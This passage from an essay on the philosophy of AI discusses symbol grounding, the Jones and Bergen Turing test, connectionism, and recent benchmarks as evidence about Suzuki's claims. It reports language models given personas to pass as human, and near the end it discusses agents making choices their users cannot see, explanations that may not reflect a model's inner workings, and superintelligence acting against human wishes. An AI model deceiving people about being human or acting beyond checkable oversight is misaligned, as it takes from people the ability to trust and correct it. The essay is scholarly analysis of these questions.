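Xu's objection would remain even if engineers gave the model a body, since a camera would only supply more impressions. Part of it can also be tested. Models now answer many questions about what would have happened otherwise, so Xu would have to show that they do this without imagining the alternatives. Yuan's case is also incomplete. The Anthropic experiments support his view of how much structure a model can recover from text, but Harnad could accept all of it and reply that the model's "Texas" is connected with the real Texas only through the people who wrote about it.

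That reply is a claim about what meaning is, and no experiment on the model will settle it. If a word's meaning lies in its connection with a thing, a system trained only on text has that meaning second-hand at best, but text may supply most of the meaning if it lies in how the word is used and what follows from it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, likewise trace the dispute over whether these models have human-like capacities or only match shallow patterns to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

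Robots make it easier to connect words with things. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained a model called RT-2 on text and images from the web together with records of a robot arm's movements. When told to pick up the extinct animal, the robot chose a toy dinosaur from the objects on a table. A machine like this can pick up Suzuki's apple but can't eat it, and nobody has explained clearly how much of the meaning of "apple" depends on being able to eat one.

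Suzuki has not published a verdict on whether language models understand. In the abstract of his talk on deep learning and language models, he gives a different reason for doubting that current methods will lead to human-like AI. He says they work only on tasks that are not open-ended and have large amounts of training data. Everyday conversation has plenty of data, but it is about as open-ended as a task can be.

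### The Turing test

In 2022 Suzuki wrote that it was still difficult for an AI to hold an everyday conversation naturally enough to pass the Turing test. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which one is the person.

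Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test in this three-party form and first released their results in 2025. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), describes just over 1,000 games among 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online. The interrogator had five minutes with two conversations shown side by side, then chose the one they thought was with the human. Some models had only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later repeated the test with 205 other people and games fixed at fifteen minutes.

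| System | Persona? | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real human nearly three times out of four, well above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. ELIZA's low score shows that they were not simply guessing. What Suzuki had called difficult in 2022 was therefore possible within about three years, at least in short conversations with people who had no special training in spotting machines.

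The persona made a large difference. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. Jones and Bergen reject the idea that the persona was just a trick, since the machine had to seem more human than the person it was competing against. But seeming human is different from being intelligent. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the better signs of a real person, and some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

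Passing the Turing test doesn't refute Searle's argument, because the person in the Chinese room also passes without understanding Chinese. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) describes how people who agree that language models have passed still disagree about whether the models think, and how some of those who deny it appeal to the Chinese room.

Jones and Bergen's results also show how little conversation can reveal about grounding. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their face that a model can easily imitate such descriptions. A machine that had never tasted an apple could probably still give a good answer when asked what one tastes like.

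## Does deep learning lead to human-like intelligence?

A machine that talks convincingly about apples may still work very differently from a person. In *The Philosophical Significance of Deep Learning*, Suzuki (2021) argues that the success of deep learning seems to support connectionism, the view that human cognition works like a neural network rather than a rule-following symbol system, but that several features of human cognition remain unexplained. He also saw no clear way to build a general system from the specialised networks of the time, although deep learning is often called the key to general AI.

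### Connectionism and the brain

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, neural networks have learned to recognise faces, read and detect simple grammatical structure, and they interested philosophers because they promised an alternative to the classical theory of the mind. On that theory, the mind processes symbols much as a digital computer does.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended the classical theory, raised the best-known objection in 1988. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". The classical theory explains this easily, because a symbol system builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rule. A network might learn one sentence and not the other, so connectionists have to explain why people who understand one always understand the other.

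Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave part of an explanation in 2023. They trained a small network on a long series of invented languages, changing the words' meanings each time, so that it had to infer from a few examples how to combine new words. On a test language it did about as well as people, who got roughly 80% of the answers right. But it failed when the answers were longer than any in its training.

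*Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) takes a more confident view than Suzuki, crediting deep networks with significant progress in overcoming the limits of older connectionist models. This makes connectionism more plausible, but a network can have a human ability without exercising it the way humans do. In the 2022 project report, Suzuki explains that AI researchers used to assume that once a computer could do a task, it would do it the same way humans do.

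He challenges this assumption by listing four differences between brains and deep networks: their structure, how they adjust their connections, how many examples they need, and what kinds of errors they make. He doesn't elaborate, but each difference is easy to illustrate.

Under structure, he mentions the number of layers and the number of recurrent connections, which form loops that feed signals back. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the Turing test experiment, has 126 layers, and signals pass through them in one direction each time it produces a piece of text. The brain's visual system has far fewer stages and many connections from later stages back to earlier ones.

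Deep networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. In its standard form, information about the error has to travel backwards through exact copies of the forward connections. Neuroscientists haven't found anything in the brain that does this.

Meta trained its LLaMa model on about 15 trillion pieces of text. By a common estimate, a 13-year-old has heard or read fewer than 100 million words, so the model had more than 100,000 times as much language to learn from. The child has other advantages, such as the ability to see, touch things and ask questions.

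Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014 that a change too small for people to notice could make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99% confidence. Suzuki (2021), in *Transparency in AI*, takes such "adversarial examples" to suggest that AI and the human mind may not work in the same way. But the difference may be smaller than the panda example suggests. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that altered images shown for less than a tenth of a second could push people towards the same mistakes as a network.

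Suzuki asks whether deep learning could be a general principle of intelligence despite these differences, and leaves the question open. Two systems could share a principle even if they have different numbers of layers. The difference in how many examples people and deep learning systems need is harder to dismiss, because a theory of cognition has to explain the human ability to learn from a few cases.

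Researchers don't fully understand deep networks, as Suzuki points out in the preface to the companion volume. By older statistical thinking, a very complex model should memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones, yet deep networks do well on new ones. The benefit of depth is also puzzling, since mathematicians had proved that a network with a single middle layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough. Matus Telgarsky gave part of the answer in 2016, when he proved that some functions that a deep network computes with few units need exponentially many in a much shallower one. Suzuki sensibly concludes that the method's limits will remain unclear as long as researchers don't know why it works.

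### Animal intelligence and specialised AI

Suzuki calls animal intelligence general because it handles perception, decisions and movement together. He admits that the term is loose, since most animals can't do sums or use language, and suggests that "autonomous" might be more accurate. In 2023 he still described all high-performing AI as specialised.

He explains the contrast through evolution. An animal has limited time, memory and energy, and its brain is shaped by its evolutionary history. It therefore settles for the best solution it can manage under these limits, which Herbert Simon called "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. A squirrel, for example, has to find food, hide it and watch for hawks. It does none of these perfectly, but it has to do all of them well enough to survive. A chess program plays chess very well but can do nothing else.

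Most AI engineers have started with systems that do one thing extremely well. To reach general AI from there, they would have to widen the range of one system or combine several. Suzuki has doubts about both methods because there is no precedent to show that either works. Animals became intelligent by a completely different route, starting as simple agents that could do a little of everything and gradually becoming more complex.

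Both methods face known obstacles. A network that learns a new task tends to lose its ability to do old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A system that combines a chess program, a translator and an image recogniser would still need a way to choose the right one for each situation, which is the problem of relevance again. In a 2019 talk, Suzuki argued that general AI based on deep learning would need transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another, and meta-learning, in which it learns how to learn. He also reports that many researchers want to combine deep networks with classical AI, though it isn't clear how.

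Large language models have made his doubt about widening a single system much less convincing. Engineers first train them on one task that looks narrow, predicting the next piece of text. But people write about law, cooking and chess, so predicting text well requires some competence in all of these. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its connections. This is a form of meta-learning that nobody had designed into the model.

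The doubt is stronger about movement. An animal's general intelligence includes controlling a body, and a language model has no body unless engineers connect it to one. In his 2021 talk, Suzuki said that a body and experience of the real world are important for general intelligence and may be indispensable. But current models have become very general without a body, at least in tasks that people can put into text or images.

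### The claim about open-ended tasks

In *Updating Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence in the Age of Deep Learning and LLM*, Suzuki states his doubt in a form that is easier to test. He accepts that contemporary AI no longer depends on programmers to identify the rules and features that matter, but he thinks the new approach works only when the task is not open-ended and there is plenty of training data.

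Suzuki probably gave this talk in Hong Kong in March 2024, though the abstract is undated. HKU's *Announcing The First Philosophy of AI Asia Workshop (PAIA) in March 20-21* lists him as a speaker, and the year comes from AIH Lab (2024), which helped to organise the workshop and has the abstract on its website. His University of Tokyo workshop paper on the current state of the philosophy of AI is also undated. It is probably from 2025, because it mentions about fifteen years of explosive progress, and elsewhere he dates the rise of deep learning to about 2010. In the paper, he asks what has become of the old questions and whether current AI raises interesting new ones.

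Suzuki leaves "open-ended" undefined in the abstract. In 2022 he had considered two tests. A task might be open-ended if people cannot set a suitable measure of success for it, or if they cannot express it as a formal operation, such as a deduction. Neither chess nor proving a theorem is open-ended by either test, so he could accept that AI does well in mathematics without changing his view.

Since he says that current AI needs both conditions, success without either one would count against him. Three results from 2026 are relevant.

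The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) designed *ARC-AGI-3* to test how well a system copes with unfamiliar environments. Each environment resembles a small computer game without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and how things behave, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with how many people need. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, as one would expect from Suzuki's claim.

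But by November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

These scores count mainly against the condition about training data, because the environments are meant to be new to the player. They are less clear evidence about open-endedness, because each environment has a fixed goal, even if the player must discover it. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar games in the meantime. The difference between 70.3% and 100% suggests that people still contribute a good deal by preparing the setting, as they did for the General Problem Solver.

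Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested open-endedness more directly in *TasteVal*. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so the results depended mostly on judgement about what to try. They compared the model with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power in its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

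These tasks are open-ended in an important sense, because nobody can list every experiment a researcher might run. Current AI still did well on them. However, the researchers could score the results, and a model can learn from a great deal of existing text about AI research. A similar result in a field with few publications would be stronger evidence.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that this "time horizon" is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation,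 models usually match or beat the skilled people tested, and they are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

The 27-hour figure fits Suzuki's view fairly well because the answers can be checked, but the progress on tasks that are hard to score fits it less well. That progress, together with TasteVal, suggests that open-ended tasks are harder for current AI but not out of reach, so "only" was too strong.

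A defender of Suzuki could reply that a task with a score is never truly open-ended. But every test needs some way to tell good work from bad, so under this reply no result could count against the claim. To keep the claim testable, the defender would have to name in advance a task that people do well and current AI should fail at. Handling an emergency scene on the road would have been a good choice in 2024, and driverless cars still have trouble with such scenes.

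### Massive trial and error

Suzuki could also point out that all these systems, even those that quickly learn an unfamiliar game, came from massive trial and error. He ends the abstract by describing the remaining challenge as building human-like AI without it. In basic training, a model predicts pieces of text trillions of times. In reinforcement learning, it attempts huge numbers of problems, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success.

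This is true, but human intelligence also came from a long process of trial and error. Suzuki himself treats animal intelligence as a product of evolution, and in 2022 he concluded that there was no clear way to reach general AI without a similar process. If training does for a model what evolution did for us, the amount of trial and error in training doesn't show that the result is unlike human intelligence.

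The comparison has limits, as a rough calculation shows. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome fits into about 750 megabytes. At two bytes each, the 405 billion numbers in LLaMa-3.1-405B take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much. A child therefore can't inherit anything like the knowledge stored in a trained model. Children must largely inherit a way of learning quickly, and they acquire most of their knowledge from their own, much smaller, experience.

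ARC-AGI-3 is useful here because wasted actions lower the score, so a model that does well has learned to handle a new environment with not much more trial and error than a person needs. Current models need an enormous amount of trial and error during training, but can need little when they meet a new problem. Suzuki's reply therefore describes a real difference between how people and machines acquire their abilities, but we can infer much less from it about what the machines can now do.

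### Tools, agents and superintelligence

Suzuki advises thinking of AI, for now, mainly as a tool that complements people. He argues in the companion volume that AI research has already achieved a lot in extending what people can do, but still has a long way to go before it can replace a person.

He gives an economic reason in the 2022 report. A general AI would have limited memory and computing power, as animals do, so it might be no better than a person at any particular task. A specialised system that did one job almost perfectly would be more useful. But generality has turned out to limit performance less than he expected. The models in METR's report are general, and they match or beat skilled people at coding.

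His other reason is that people and machines have different strengths. In his 2021 talk he lists poor memory, slow processing, fatigue and bias among the human weaknesses that AI could help overcome. In an example from the report, a supermarket manager who once had to set prices from personal experience or a few figures can now use sales data from every branch. Suzuki compares this use of AI to a telescope or a microscope.

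Suzuki says little about superintelligence, meaning an AI with general intelligence greater than ours. In the preface to the companion volume, he writes that AI's strength at games such as Go and shogi makes it conceivable that one will appear. He then raises the question of whether people could control it if it acted against their wishes. Pessimists, he notes, think they couldn't, so they oppose research that might lead to it. He doesn't take sides, and sets the matter aside as a long-term problem outside the book's scope.

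The step from games to superintelligence is weak by Suzuki's own standards, because playing Go well is the kind of specialised skill he contrasts with general intelligence. TasteVal is a better reason to take the possibility seriously, since designing AI research is open-ended and could help to produce more capable systems. It also suggests that AI could surpass people at research before it has the all-round competence of an animal, so the problem may be closer than his ordering implies.

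Autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, make the line between tool and replacement harder to draw. Unlike a telescope, an agent working through a 27-hour programming task makes many choices that its user never sees. Suzuki partly allows for this, because he distinguishes replacing a person completely from replacing them in part of their work, and counts driverless cars as partial replacements. But in the companion volume he treats "tool" and "complement" as one category, and "agent" and "replacement" as another. A programming agent can belong to both, since it acts on its own but works toward a goal a person set.

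The user's control then depends on being able to check the agent's work. Calling the agent a tool doesn't solve the difficulty with checking that Suzuki identifies in the 2022 report. A system that solves problems in a way unlike ours may make mistakes that no person would make, and the easier its explanations are to follow, the further they may be from what actually happened inside it.

Agents also give reason to question his advice about which decisions people should keep. In medicine, he would let AI read the scans and have a doctor choose the treatment in light of the patient's wishes. He warns that letting AI choose the treatment would bring back the frame problem or something like it. This argument weakens as AI gets better at open-ended decisions. Anyone who still wants the doctor to decide would need a different reason, for example that patients are entitled to a decision from someone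 who can be held responsible for it.
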